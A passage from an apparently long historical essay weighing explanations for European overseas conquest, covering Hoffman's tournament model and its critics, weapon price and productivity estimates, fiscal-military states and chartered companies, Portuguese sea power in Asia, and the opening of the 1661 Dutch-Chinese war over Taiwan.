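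By Hoffman's figures, China was at war with foreign enemies 56 percent of the time between 1500 and 1799, slightly more than France (52 percent) or England (53 percent). Without wars against nomads, the Chinese figure falls to 3 percent, so his account of China holds only if guns were of little use against nomads.

The historian Tonio Andrade (2016), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out*, argues that guns were in fact very useful against nomads. Chinese armies used them with considerable success on the steppe frontier from the fourteenth century, and officials designed shorter, faster-firing guns for use on horseback. He also objects that Hoffman generally leaves out wars against rebels and pirates. These wars were often large, especially when one dynasty was replacing another, and both sides used guns.

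In Andrade's chronology, Chinese weapons improved quickly when war was frequent, from 1350 to 1450 and from 1550 to 1683. Progress slowed during the quieter century between those periods and again after 1760, when the Qing dynasty had few serious enemies left. He suggests that the frequency of war may explain this pattern without Hoffman's extra conditions, which would bring the argument back close to Kennedy's.

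India matters a great deal here because it is Hoffman's best reason for rejecting the simpler theory. Andrade thinks that Indian armies probably did innovate rapidly in the eighteenth century. Hoffman had already argued that even historians who defend Indian military skill trace most of the advances to the West. Neither offers a measure of Indian innovation that could settle the disagreement.

Andrade also doubts that China's size slowed the spread of new weapons. Officials who captured Portuguese guns in southern China in 1522 sent them 1,500 miles to Beijing, where workshops were making copies by the next year. He adds that guns first developed in the thirteenth century during wars between very large states, including the Southern Song empire and the Mongols. This is a good objection to the idea that states had to be small, but it weakens the model less, because the model requires rivals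 to be well matched, not small. Hoffman himself suggests that China might have kept its lead if the Mongols had not conquered the Southern Song and reunited the country.

The tournament model also does not explain why Europe stayed divided. Hoffman attributes this to political history, including the long period without strong states after the fall of Rome and the popes' efforts to prevent a new empire. The historian Walter Scheidel (2017) finds this the least persuasive part of the argument. He argues that Western Europe lay further from the steppe than the other regions Hoffman compares, so nomads were less likely to conquer it and its rulers had less need of a great empire to keep them out. Peter Turchin, who is sympathetic to the model, also thinks that distance from the steppe kept Europe divided. If they are right, geography helped create both the rivalry among European states and their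 interest in guns.

### What happened to the price of guns

Surviving records of what Europeans paid for weapons allow a separate test. Hoffman (2011), in *Prices, the military revolution, and western Europe's comparative advantage in violence*, collected prices from England, France and Germany to see whether weapon makers became more productive.

A weapon's price can fall just because iron or labour has become cheaper, so Hoffman compared the price of each weapon with the cost of the skilled labour, metal, wood and capital that went into it. If many small workshops compete and newcomers can enter the trade, prices stay close to the cost of production. Under those conditions, when the price of a gun falls relative to the price of its inputs, gunmakers must be getting more out of the same inputs, which economists call growth in total factor productivity.

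The records were too patchy for a full calculation in most cases, so he assumed that labour made up half the cost and split the rest equally among the other inputs. Other splits gave nearly the same results. As a second check, he compared weapons with civilian goods that craftsmen made in roughly similar ways, using nails in France and spades in England. The table gives his estimates of productivity growth in percent per year:

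| Weapon | Period | Compared with inputs | Compared with nails or spades |
|---|---|---|---|
| French artillery | 1463–1785 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| French muskets | 1475–1792 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| English artillery | 1382–1439 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| English muskets | 1620–1678 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| English pistols | 1556–1706 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Frankfurt handguns | 1399–1431 | 3.0 | – |

These rates are high for the time. In most large sectors before industrialisation, productivity grew by 0.1 percent a year or less. At 0.6 percent a year for 322 years, French founders would have been making almost seven times as much artillery from the same inputs by the end. The Frankfurt figure covers some of the earliest handguns. In that case, we know productivity grew because metalworkers learned to make the guns with less copper.

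Some of the estimates are much firmer than others. The estimate for French artillery is statistically strong, but it includes a switch from bronze to cast iron in the seventeenth century. Iron guns cost much less per kilogram but had to be heavier, so Hoffman's prices by weight probably overstate the saving. The growth of 0.1 percent for French muskets is too small to distinguish from zero, and the comparison of English muskets with spades uses only seven musket prices. Still, every estimate is positive, and Hoffman gives good reasons to think several are too low. The French musket series, for example, treats a flintlock of 1750 as the same product as the clumsier matchlock it replaced.

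To capture some of the missing improvement, he estimated how many successful shots an average French infantryman could fire in a minute. In about 1600, only two soldiers in five had a gun. Each gun could fire once a minute and misfired half the time, which gives 0.2 successful shots per man. By 1700, bayonets had made pikemen unnecessary, so every man had a gun, and flintlocks misfired only a third of the time, which raised the rate to 0.67. By 1750, ramrods and paper cartridges had tripled the speed of loading, and the rate reached 2.

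This is a tenfold increase in 150 years, or about 1.5 percent a year. (Hoffman's 2012 article gives a more cautious figure of sixfold or more.) More guns per man account for a factor of two and a half, faster loading for a factor of three, and greater reliability for a factor of one and a third. The calculation counts shots rather than hits, and it relies on rounded assumptions about loading and misfires. But even with large errors in those assumptions, French infantry had far more firepower in 1750 than in 1600.

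### Two Chinese prices

None of this shows that Europe improved faster than Asia, because no comparable series exists for any Asian country. The most that Hoffman could do was compare a few prices from single years:

| Place and date | Weapon | Price in grams of silver | Price relative to food (England = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England, 1620–1621 | Muskets | 76 | 100 |
| France, 1601–1625 | Matchlock muskets | 86 | 96 |
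| China, 1619 | Matchlock muskets | 150 | 345–549 |
| China, 1630 | "Hawk muskets" | 374 | 535–852 |

Relative to food, Chinese muskets cost roughly three to nine times as much as European ones. The lower Chinese figures are based on European wheat prices, and the higher ones on European flour prices. In silver, the Chinese guns cost only two to five times as much as the English ones. The rest of the gap comes from the low price of rice in China.

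Both Chinese prices come from the official Xu Guangqi, who was urging the Ming court to adopt western weapons. Hoffman concedes that they may be too few to support a firm conclusion and that the 1630 price might be for a special weapon. Andrade adds that they come from a single source in northern China, when war had made guns scarce. He doubts that guns in the southern coastal provinces, which were known for their metalworkers, cost much more than guns in Europe. Hoffman has one price for India, from 1819. Relative to food, Indian guns cost about 50% more than the cheap guns Britain had exported to Africa some years earlier, but they cost less in silver.

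Measuring gun prices against food also limits what the comparison can prove. It shows how much food a ruler had to give up to buy a musket, and so whether Europe had a comparative advantage in making guns. But Hoffman notes in his book that much of his argument concerns absolute advantage, meaning that Europeans got more military strength out of the same resources. A high musket price relative to rice in China is poor evidence for that, since it may only mean that Chinese farmers were very productive.

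The movement of weapons and experts is better evidence of a European advantage. European gunfounders and officers found work across Asia, and rulers there bought European arms, while very little of this trade went the other way. This suggests that Europeans had knowledge worth paying for, but it does not show how large their advantage was in battle.

### From better guns to conquest

Hoffman acknowledges that cheaper guns need not lead to conquest. He also points to improvements in tactics, training, supply and war finance that price data do not measure, and to divisions among the peoples Europeans fought. Those divisions are a separate kind of cause, since fighting within Europe could not have produced them. Jari Eloranta (2016), an economic historian, finds Hoffman's model persuasive overall but thinks it still gives too little weight to whether rulers paid for their wars with taxes or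 loans.

The historian Elizabeth Heath (2018) makes a related criticism, that Hoffman passes over the long period in which armed trade turned into territorial rule and neglects how local people and conditions shaped the result. The model does leave this out. It has two rulers who compete for the same prize, and no third party who might lend one of them an army or let him build a fort. *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* deals with allies separately, arguing that European technology attracted them.

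Europe's lead in weapons also seems to have come too late to explain its early conquests. By Hoffman's estimates, French infantry fire tripled between 1700 and 1750, growing about as much as it had in the whole previous century. Turchin dates Europe's lead over China in weapons to 1700 or perhaps even 1800, and Andrade thinks that China fell significantly behind only in the eighteenth century. Such a lead could have helped the East India Company in Bengal, but it came two centuries after the Portuguese took Malacca. The tournament also does not explain the steel swords and horses that helped the Spaniards in Mexico and Peru, since armies across Eurasia had both long before it began.

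## Taxes, public debt and trading companies

A ruler with better guns still had to pay for soldiers, ships and food. In *The Sinews of Power* (1989), the historian John Brewer attributed Britain's rise in the eighteenth century largely to its ability to pay for war. He called Britain a fiscal-military state, one that organizes its taxes, borrowing and administration mainly for that purpose.

Most large European states spent their money in much the same way. By Hoffman's figures, armies and navies took 40 to 80 percent of the major powers' budgets. In France during the Thirty Years War the share reached 95 percent, counting subsidies to allies and payments on old war debts. Britain stood out for how much it could raise. The table gives Hoffman's estimates of the taxes under central government control, in grams of silver per head:

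| Country | 1578 | 1776 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 3.6 | 7.0 | 2-fold |
| France | 16.7 | 61.1 | 4-fold |
| England | 10.5 | 180.1 | 17-fold |

In 1776 England's government collected about 26 times as much silver per head as China's, up from three times as much in 1578. But China had about 259 million people and England fewer than seven million, so China's government still collected more in total, roughly 1,800 tonnes of silver against 1,200. Silver also bought more food in China, so the per-head gap in real resources was smaller than the gap in silver.

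### Excise and debt

Brewer gave much of the credit to the excise, a tax on goods made or sold inside the country, such as beer. Salaried officials visited breweries and workshops to measure what they produced, and excise revenue grew faster than revenue from customs duties, which merchants paid at the ports. It helped that England had long since abolished internal trade barriers. According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Brewer argued that England was in significant ways the most centralised state in Europe.

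In *Dissecting the Sinews of Power*, Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2022) question how domestic these taxes were. Tea, tobacco and foreign spirits were subject to excise as well as customs. When they separated imported goods from British ones, they found that imports supplied more than half of indirect tax revenue around 1800. If so, part of Britain's fiscal strength resulted from overseas expansion and cannot explain how that expansion began.

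Taxes alone could not cover a major war, because costs rose sharply within months while new taxes took much longer to bring in money, so governments borrowed the difference. A funded debt is a long-term loan for which the government sets aside a particular tax to pay the interest. Lenders who wanted their money back could sell their claim to someone else, so the state did not have to repay them on a fixed date.

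England began its permanent public debt in 1694 by borrowing from the new Bank of England at 8 percent. By the 1750s the government could borrow long-term at 3 to 4 percent, because lenders had come to trust Parliament to vote the taxes that paid them. The province of Holland, the richest part of the Dutch Republic, had paid 4 percent since 1655.

The lower rate let a government borrow more for the same annual interest. Suppose it can set aside £1 million a year for interest. At 8 percent this supports a loan of £12.5 million, and at 4 percent a loan of £25 million. Spread over a five-year war, the first loan adds £2.5 million a year to its spending and the second adds £5 million. If its other revenue is £8 million a year, it can spend £10.5 million a year at the higher rate and £13 million at the lower one. A rival with a revenue of £12 million but no credit would outspend it in the first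 case but not in the second. The borrower must keep paying £1 million a year for as long as the debt lasts. Britain added nearly £60 million to its debt in this way during the Seven Years War of 1756 to 1763.

Spain, by contrast, struggled to pay for its long war against the Dutch rebels. Philip II had American silver and far more subjects than there were rebels, but he stopped paying his creditors four times, and his unpaid troops mutinied. Spain was also fighting elsewhere, so credit was only one reason the Dutch outlasted it.

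The Qing and Mughal emperors had no funded debt, so there is no interest rate to compare with these. The Ottomans mostly raised advances by selling the right to collect taxes. These arrangements were not necessarily a weakness. Hoffman suggests that a large empire could move resources from a province at peace to one at war, while smaller European states had to borrow against future revenue.

### Conquest at private risk

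Private money funded the first American conquests, nearly two centuries before Britain developed its public credit. The Spanish crown licensed an expedition, contributed little else and claimed a fifth of any treasure. The leaders raised funds from merchants and officials who expected a share of the plunder, and foot soldiers also served for shares. Phillips and Sharman (2020), in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*, quote the historian Henry Kamen's judgement that the crown used no Spanish army for conquest in the Americas. Sharman is the revisionist who stresses European deference in Asia.

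The rewards for the men could be enormous. Atahualpa's ransom came to 13 tons of silver and more than 6 tons of gold, and Hoffman estimates that Pizarro and his men would have had to work as labourers in Spain for more than 250 years to earn as much. He thinks that without a few early windfalls like this, the voyages of conquest might have petered out.

Private adventurers could get weapons easily. In early seventeenth-century Paris or London, a musket cost an unskilled labourer two or three weeks' wages. Military experience was scarcer. Roughly 2,100 Europeans took part in the conquest of Mexico, and of the 153 whose occupations are known, only 28 percent had been soldiers, sailors, gunners or the like. Hoffman calculates that a random group of 167 western Europeans, the size of Pizarro's force, would almost certainly have included at least one veteran. His assumptions imply an average of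 five or six, which might be enough to train the others but too few to form an army themselves. Many of Pizarro's men had instead learned to fight in the Americas.

Hoffman also argues that rulers elsewhere in Eurasia made such ventures harder. The Ming emperors barred most maritime trade from 1372 to 1567, and by 1640 Japan's shoguns had forbidden almost everyone to travel abroad. Under Islamic law a partnership ended whenever a partner died, which ruled out investments that took decades to pay off. Chinese merchants traded all over Southeast Asia despite the bans, but they usually lacked a government willing to back them when they used force.

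### The Dutch company of 1602

Dutch merchants first sailed to Asia in partnerships that lasted a single voyage. Private investors paid for the ships and cargo and divided the proceeds when the ships came home. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2010), in *An Admiralty for Asia*, count 66 ships that left between 1595 and 1601. Merchants who invested in all the Amsterdam expeditions earned an average of 27 percent a year. The state helped by lending cannon and waiving customs duties.

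These partnerships competed with one another for spices, and they could not maintain forts in Asia because they closed their books after each voyage. In March 1602 the States General, the central assembly of the Dutch Republic, merged them into the Dutch East India Company. *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company* (Reynders and Gerritsen 2009) gives the terms in English. For 21 years, no other Dutch ships could sail east of the Cape of Good Hope or through the Straits of Magellan, apart from a few with earlier permits. The company could make agreements with Asian rulers in the name of the States General, build forts, keep troops, and appoint governors and judges. Its governors and soldiers swore loyalty to both the state and the company.

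Any resident of the Republic could invest in the company, with no minimum. The company began with about 6 million guilders, according to Weapons and Warfare. The state charged it 25,000 guilders for the charter, then invested that sum in the company for a stake of about 0.4 percent.

Pooling the money also spread the risk. A merchant who put his whole fortune into one ship with a one-in-ten chance of sinking would be ruined one time in ten. If he divided it among shares in thirty such ships, he could expect to lose about a tenth of it and could plan for that loss.

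The capital was not permanent at first. The charter let investors withdraw their money after ten years, but in 1612 the States General excused the directors from paying them out. After that, an investor who wanted to leave had to sell his shares. Gelderblom, de Jong and Jonker (2013), in *The Formative Years of the Modern Corporation*, conclude that the company's legal form owed more to repeated repairs to a flawed design than to foresight.

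*The Transition to Locked In Capital in the First Public Corporations* explains that once capital was permanent, investors could no longer punish managers by threatening to withdraw their money, even if the managers spent it on the state's wars. In 1609 Isaac le Maire, one of the Dutch company's original directors, sent the Republic's highest official a long complaint about the board's policy, and shareholders protested again in the 1620s. According to Gelderblom and colleagues, these protests failed because the States General wanted a strong military presence in Asia as part of its war against Spain. The Republic could therefore fund part of its fighting overseas with its merchants' savings.

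### Why rulers used companies, and how the companies fared

Phillips and Sharman call such bodies company-states. According to Blumlo's *Review of Outsourcing Empire*, their book *Outsourcing Empire* argues that these were neither private merchant companies nor arms of European states. Rulers wanted the profits of overseas expansion but had too little money and too few officials to pursue it themselves. Granting a monopoly cost them almost nothing and gave investors a reason to bear the risk.

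Phillips and Sharman argue that the companies then did better than their competitors for several reasons. Their own soldiers and warships protected their trade more cheaply and reliably than hired protection. They could survive a failed voyage or a fall in the price of pepper that would have ruined a smaller venture. They also found ways to manage employees who were months away by ship. The English East India Company let its staff trade on their own account, while the Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in Canada, searched ships and intercepted private letters. Finally, a company could present itself to an Asian ruler as a humble petitioner without embarrassing a European king.

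Their record was mixed, however. Most of the details in the table come from Phillips and Sharman:

| Company | Started | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| English East India Company | 1600 | Needed a government loan in 1773; lost its rule over India to the Crown after the rebellion of 1857 |
| Dutch East India Company | 1602 | Was bankrupt by 1800; its territories passed to the Dutch state |
| Danish East India Company | 1616 | Had too little capital and soon depended on the king |
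| Dutch West India Company | 1621 | Lost its part of Brazil to the Portuguese; needed new capital in 1674; closed in 1792 |
| Portuguese Brazil Company | 1649 | Paid a single dividend before it closed |
| French East India Company | 1664 | Operated under tight royal control and struggled to attract investors |
| Hudson's Bay Company | 1670 | Gave up its governing powers in 1870 |

Some of these failures came only after many years. The Dutch East India Company lasted almost two centuries and got into trouble when it acquired more territory. For most of the eighteenth century, the growing cost of governing its possessions exceeded its revenue from trade.

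Phillips and Sharman blame the failure of the French, Danish and Portuguese companies on kings who wanted private money but would not give investors control. French kings broke every guarantee they had made to shareholders, and the shares became so unattractive that nobles could buy them instead of paying a fine. This explanation is plausible, but Amsterdam and London also had much more capital than Copenhagen or Lisbon, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference came from how the companies were run.

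### How much of the money reached Asia

Before 1750, very little of the money European states raised went directly to Asia, which counts against fiscal strength as an explanation for European expansion. In 1609 the Dutch East India Company spent 420,000 guilders on its military in Asia. Hoffman points out that the Dutch government spent about 7 million that year, almost 17 times as much, even though it had just signed a truce with Spain. By the 1630s the government was spending 20 million a year, nearly 50 times the company's 1609 figure. The company was also spending more by then, so the true ratio was probably lower.

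The company also had to make a profit, which limited how much it could fight. VOC Warfare's *Capital* cites the historian Femme Gaastra's estimates that military costs made up about a fifth of the company's spending in Europe and a third in Asia. For European states the share could reach 90 percent. The company also paid the States General 1.5 million guilders in 1647 to renew its charter, according to About the North's *Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*.

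Portugal is the main exception, since the crown paid for the defence of its Asian ports. Phillips and Sharman describe officials who used their three-year terms to divert royal income into their own pockets, which left the forces short of money. In the first half of the seventeenth century the Dutch company took Malacca and several other strongholds from the Portuguese. Direct state funding evidently did not guarantee success, although Portugal was also smaller and poorer than its rival.

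European state budgets probably mattered more in Asia through the military development they had already paid for. Hoffman argues that private ventures could never have developed European weapons with their own money, but could use the ships, guns and fortress designs that rulers' wars had produced. On this view, Europe's taxpayers paid for the learning that the tournament model describes, and the companies got the results cheaply. The argument is strongest for warships and forts. The companies could also raise large sums in the financial markets of Amsterdam and London, which had grown up partly around government debt.

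State money reached Asia on a larger scale only in the mid-eighteenth century, when Britain and France extended their wars to India. The British government sent naval forces to fight the French, and the East India Company also used them against the ruler of Bengal. Once the Company controlled Bengal's taxes, it could make Indian taxpayers pay much of the cost of its later wars.

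## Strength at sea and weakness on land

The Portuguese had no territory like Bengal to tax, but their armed ships made customs duties and trade monopolies possible. *Moving Beyond the Military Revolution* (Carvalhal, Murteira and de Jesus, 2023) notes that their administration in Asia took most of its revenue from these two sources.

A large sailing ship suited this work much better than an army did. An army on the march had to find food every day, drag its guns over bad roads and keep a safe way back. A ship carried months of food, heavy guns already in position and thick timber that protected the crew, who could often sail away if a fight went badly. Unlike a galley, it didn't need oars, so a fairly small crew could move a lot of artillery, and the sides of the hull had room for guns.

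In *Guns, Sails and Empires* (1965), Carlo Cipolla made this ship the centre of his explanation. He asked why Europeans could force their way to the Spice Islands and take control of the major sea routes after the end of the fifteenth century. He argued that motive could not explain this, because Europeans had wanted a way around Muslim middlemen for centuries. They lacked the means until they combined heavy guns with ocean-going sailing ships.

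Unlike the military revolution thesis, Cipolla's argument does not depend on special drill, large armies or a strong fiscal state. Portugal had a permanent, partly state-owned ocean navy in the sixteenth century, but Carvalhal and his co-authors find that it never became a fiscal-military state like England or the Dutch Republic.

Putting heavy guns on a ship was difficult. *Contractor states and globalization of the market for naval artillery technology (1500–1750)* (Cossart, 2024) cites a warning in a Chinese treatise of the 1560s that a gun firing a ball of about five pounds would rip a war junk open. Some guns on European ships fired balls of thirty pounds or more. In Cossart's view, Asian armies narrowed the gap in firearms on land while the gap at sea widened.

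Cheap iron guns helped to widen Europe's advantage at sea. English founders began casting them successfully in the 1540s, at a third or a quarter of the price of bronze. Navies avoided them for decades because they were heavy and had a reputation for bursting, but merchants bought them eagerly. When Spain seized 47 northern European merchant ships in 1585, officials found 422 guns on board, about nine per ship, and more than 90 percent were cast iron. Cossart concludes that trade, more than war between states, developed this technology. This conclusion fits poorly with Hoffman's tournament model, in which rulers' military spending drives improvement, although merchants needed guns partly to defend against the many privateers that rulers' wars produced.

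### Diu, 1509

In 1508 a fleet from Mamluk Egypt defeated a Portuguese squadron at Chaul, on India's west coast, and the Portuguese viceroy, Francisco de Almeida, lost his son. Almeida caught up with the fleet at Diu, a port in Gujarat, on 3 February 1509. According to a Portuguese account translated in *The Portuguese in the Sea of Oman*, he had 18 sailing ships and 1,300 fighting men. Egypt had six large ships and six galleys there, and the ruler of Calicut had sent 80 boats the size of fishing boats.

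According to Live History India's *How the Battle of Diu Changed World History*, the Mamluk admiral took a defensive position in the channel between Diu island and the mainland. The Portuguese bombarded his ships and rammed his flagship. Their broadside guns, mounted along the sides of the ships, sank a galley. De Jesus (2021), in *Reassessing Portuguese military superiority in Asia in the sixteenth century*, treats this as a good example of Portuguese naval superiority and cites a naval historian who thinks it was the first time gunfire sank a ship of European origin.

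Boarding and divisions among their opponents also helped the Portuguese win at Diu. The Portuguese account lists four ships and two galleys captured, which had to be boarded. The Egyptians had quarrelled with their allies, and Malik Ayyaz, the lord of Diu, had withdrawn inland before the fighting began. He afterwards had to pay Portugal a yearly tribute. The battle is good evidence that Portuguese ships could destroy a war fleet in Asian waters, but weaker evidence that they could do it by gunnery at a distance.

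### A tax on passing ships

The Portuguese claimed sovereignty over the Indian Ocean and required Asian ships to buy a pass, the cartaz. Hancock (2021) calls this system a protection racket, in which a ship with a pass had to call at a Portuguese-controlled port and pay customs duties before continuing its voyage. The Portuguese could confiscate the goods of any ship without a pass.

Whether a merchant paid for a Portuguese pass would have depended on his chance of getting caught without one. If the pass, the duties and the detour together cost 6 percent of a cargo's value, paying made sense when the chance of losing the whole cargo was above 6 percent. The Portuguese therefore needed only enough ships near the main ports and straits to keep the risk above that level, rather than enough to patrol the entire ocean. On any route where they had too few, merchants did better to sail without a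 pass.

Muslim traders began to sail from Aceh, in northern Sumatra, to the Red Sea by way of the Maldives, which kept them away from the Indian coast. Ottoman mercenaries protected them, with help from corsairs based at Calicut, and the Ottoman state organised convoys. Cossart writes that the Ottomans were commercially dominant in the Indian Ocean in the 1540s, three decades after the Portuguese took Malacca.

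Even a perfect monopoly of the route to Europe would have covered only a small part of Asia's spice trade. Pearson (2008), in *The system in operation*, estimates that Europe took at most a quarter of Asia's spices in 1500, while China took perhaps three quarters of Southeast Asia's pepper. Europe's share then rose considerably, but Asian production may have doubled over the century. The Portuguese share must have been smaller than Europe's, since spices also reached Europe through the Red Sea. However, the passes let the Portuguese tax some of the trade within Asia.

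### Better ships or an empty sea?

Cipolla argues that Europeans dominated the ocean because they had a better weapon. Sharman thinks they also had very little competition. In *Power and Profit at Sea*, he grants that Europeans had a technical capacity to control the seas that eastern empires lacked, but he gives equal weight to the Europeans' cultural inclination to do so. In *Gunboat Diplomacy*, he adds that non-Western powers with equivalent technology almost never used naval force on a large scale for commercial gain. He therefore holds that Europeans won supremacy at sea by default, because land empires were indifferent to it.

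Mughal India fits the argument fairly well, although "indifference" may be the wrong word for its policy. The Mughals had no imperial navy, but they could make Europeans provide some naval services. Under an agreement of 1624, the English East India Company had to assist all ships belonging to Surat, the empire's main western port. When piracy increased near the Red Sea late in the century, the Dutch, English and French companies had to escort Surat's merchant ships. Cossart suggests that hiring European ships was often cheaper than building a fleet and training crews, so the lack of a navy need not mean that emperors didn't care about the sea. De Jesus also reports that recent research has complicated the older view that Indian rulers ignored trade, since local sultans often welcomed merchants and looked after them.

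The argument that Europeans controlled the sea by default is harder to apply to the states that fought for it. In 1537 Ottoman officials seized the Venetian merchant ships in Egypt and forced their gunners, pilots and craftsmen to join a fleet at Suez. The fleet sailed to India the next year and failed to take Diu from the Portuguese, who by then had a fortress there. Aceh, with Ottoman guns and expertise, won back part of the spice trade. On the Malabar coast of southwest India, Muslim captains from Kannur used small sailing and rowing boats to harass the Portuguese as far as Ceylon in the 1520s and 1530s.

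None of these opponents drove the Portuguese off the open ocean. They did best when they fought in coastal waters, where oars were more useful, or sailed around the patrols. At Banten in Java in 1597, a Javanese fleet of rowing boats surprised and captured three large Portuguese galleys. The Portuguese galleons were close by, but strong winds and the tide kept them at anchor.

Oman's rulers went further and built a fleet of western-style ships that Europeans feared in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. They also took Muscat and Mombasa from the Portuguese. Cossart thinks Oman made this effort because, unlike the Mughals, it could not hire European ships. If so, even a small state could acquire the technology when it had a strong enough reason, which supports Sharman.

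Persia, by contrast, failed to build an effective navy even though it had the motive and the ships. In the 1730s its ruler, Nader Shah, could afford to buy several ships from the English company, but he struggled to find skilled and reliable crews. In 1735 the Ottomans defeated his fleet near Basra with the help of two English ships that they had seized, and in 1740 his Arab sailors mutinied and killed the admiral. A warship depended on gunners, pilots, ropemakers and carpenters, and Europe had far more of them because it had far more shipping.

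Better ships therefore seem to have given Europeans an advantage in open water, and it lasted partly because the richest Asian states had little reason to pay to match it.

### Why the Portuguese lost to the Dutch

The Dutch East India Company took most of Portugal's Asian strongholds between 1605 and 1663. One explanation is that the Portuguese had adapted too well to fighting in Asia. According to the historian Vítor Rodrigues, they needed rowing boats to fight opponents in coastal waters, so over the sixteenth century they used fewer large sailing warships. They also spread their cannon across a growing number of forts and small vessels. When the Dutch arrived, the Portuguese had few big ships ready, and those carried too few guns. If this explanation is complete, the Dutch victories seem to show that up-to-date European methods beat the Asian methods the Portuguese had adopted.

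Murteira (2019), in *A guerra naval luso-neerlandesa na Ásia no século xvii*, accepts that the Dutch were better at sea but thinks this explains only part of the outcome of their war with the Portuguese. In every fight between large ships for which he could establish the number of guns on both sides, the Dutch ships carried more. They were also more manoeuvrable, so their captains could usually choose whether to bombard or board. In two battles off Malacca in 1606, the Portuguese lost nine large ships, their worst naval losses to the Dutch in Asia.

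However, the government in Lisbon knew about the shortage and sent eleven relief fleets of galleons between 1601 and 1629. Many of the ships sank on the way or turned back. The Dutch company was new to the route around Africa, but it regularly sent warships and kept its Asian fleet growing. Portugal failed to do the same more because of problems with its own shipping than because of anything it had learned in Asia. Carvalhal and his co-authors describe a crisis in Portuguese shipbuilding, caused partly by deforestation.

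Murteira's best evidence comes from the Atlantic, because a century of fighting Asian rowing boats cannot explain defeats in the English Channel. Spanish and Portuguese ships had too few guns and too little mobility there against the English in 1588 and the Dutch in 1639. Portuguese merchants in the Atlantic also gave up on armed escorts and took to light, fast ships known as "caravels for fleeing". Merchants in Asia, both Portuguese and local, had done the same.

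Asian forces were also partly responsible for Portuguese defeats usually credited to the Dutch. The Portuguese at Goa sent three large expeditions against the Dutch and their hosts in Southeast Asia between 1597 and 1606. Banten defeated the first, Ternate in the Spice Islands withstood a siege by the second, and Aceh repelled a landing by the third, all without Dutch help in those fights. Dutch guns also contributed, driving the second expedition away from Banten before the siege and destroying much of the third off Malacca. But the Portuguese had been failing in the region since the 1520s, long before the Dutch arrived.

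If Murteira is right, the Dutch victories are poor evidence of how Europe compared with Asia in general, because northern Europeans were pulling ahead of Spain and Portugal at sea in both oceans.

### Away from the boats

On land the Portuguese did best where water protected them. At Cochin in 1504, about 130 of them and the small army of a local ally held off the ruler of Calicut, whose men had to attack through narrow openings in a lagoon while Portuguese boats moved quickly from one to the next. Some Portuguese chroniclers wrote of 80,000 attackers, but De Jesus puts the number at around 5,000 at most. The odds reported for other famous victories may be exaggerated too.

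In 1547 Governor João de Castro landed near Broach, in Gujarat, with some 1,800 men from 120 small vessels. The sultan had about 5,000 men, with cavalry, field guns and war elephants. The Gujaratis began to retreat and the Portuguese followed, until Castro realised that the sultan was luring them away from their boats. Horsemen could have cut them off in open country, where they had no means of retreat. Castro ordered his men back to the landing place, and the sultan declined to attack them there.

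A shortage of food would have stopped a longer march anyway. At a kilogram of food a day, 1,800 men eat 54 tonnes in a month. A single ship could carry that, but on land it would take more than two thousand porters carrying 25 kilograms each, and the porters would also have to eat. Local allies could provide food and transport, but the expedition then depended on them.

A shortage of men also limited European power on land. Portugal rarely raised an army of more than 20,000 men at home, and Cossart thinks that shipping large armies to Asia and feeding them would have taken too long and cost too much. Disease killed many of those who did go, and the Dutch company had to keep sending large numbers of sailors to replace those who died in the tropics.

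The Portuguese could still win a land battle. When their ships' guns failed to break a fort near Goa in 1512, Governor Afonso de Albuquerque beat its defenders in the field with pikemen and arquebusiers (men with early muskets). These troops were trained in formations that veterans had brought from the wars in Italy. De Jesus points out that this partly contradicts Sharman's claim that Europeans fought in almost entirely different ways overseas. But such battles were rare, and Albuquerque's attack on the walled port of Aden failed the next year.

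More often, the Portuguese put pressure on inland rulers by burning ports and blockading harbours. Castro could also threaten the trade of Bijapur, the sultanate inland from Goa, because its army relied on sulphur and horses that the Portuguese brought from the Persian Gulf. This helped him negotiate for peace but did not give him Bijapur's land or taxes.

### What a coastal fort could do

A fort gave ships a safe harbour and a place to collect duties, and it depended on ships to survive a siege. Diu held out for almost eight months in 1546 against a Gujarati army with heavy artillery. Ships from Goa then brought a relief force. The besiegers expected it to land near their camp, but it surprised them by attacking from the fortress. The Portuguese captured 36 bronze guns.

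Parker's artillery fortress had little to do with this. The Portuguese built their first bastioned front in Asia at Diu in 1546–47, apparently to replace what the 1546 siege had wrecked. De Jesus attributes Diu's survival in both 1538 and 1546 to its supply line by sea. Small reinforcements also reached Chaul by sea when the sultan of Ahmadnagar besieged it in 1570–71, although according to some Indian chronicles, bribery ended that siege.

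The Portuguese garrison at Ternate waited through a long siege for help from Goa or Malacca, but no ships came, and it lost the fort in 1575.

Holding a fort also did not mean controlling the country behind it. *Spain and the Military Revolution* describes the same problem in Spain's North African ports, much closer to home. The garrisons occasionally raided the interior but never broke out of their enclaves, and they depended almost entirely on supplies from Spain. Ceuta, one of these ports, was under siege from 1694 to 1720.

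## A direct test: Dutch and Chinese forces on Taiwan, 1661–1668

Persia and Oman both captured strong Portuguese forts in the seventeenth century, but by then Portugal was short of ships, men and money. The Dutch East India Company, by contrast, was near the height of its power when a Chinese army invaded Taiwan, its largest colony, in 1661. Andrade (2011), in *An Accelerating Divergence?*, uses the war that followed to compare Dutch and Chinese forces one component at a time.

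The war is a good test because both sides had some of the best guns and ships of the day and both left detailed records. The Dutch kept a daily register in their fort, the Chinese commander's chronicler wrote an account of the campaigns, and a captured Dutch surveyor, Philip Meij, kept a diary in the Chinese camp. Andrade considers it the most important war between Chinese and western European forces before the Opium War of 1839–1842.

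The Chinese commander was Zheng Chenggong, whom Europeans called Koxinga. His father, a pirate who became an imperial official, had built a trading network across East and Southeast Asia. According to Andrade's *Lessons from Europe's First War with China*, it probably earned more in a year than the Dutch and English East India Companies combined. Koxinga spent the money on a war against the Manchus, who were conquering China for their new Qing dynasty. After they defeated him at Nanjing in 1659, he chose Taiwan as a base for continuing the war.

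He arrived on 30 April 1661 with about 250 vessels and at least 20,000 experienced soldiers. The Dutch had three ships and about 1,000 men in Fort Zeelandia, many of them sick or drunk, by the account in Andrade (2008), *Did Zheng Chenggong Need a Drunk German's Help to Capture the Dutch Colony of Taiwan?*

### Muskets and cannon

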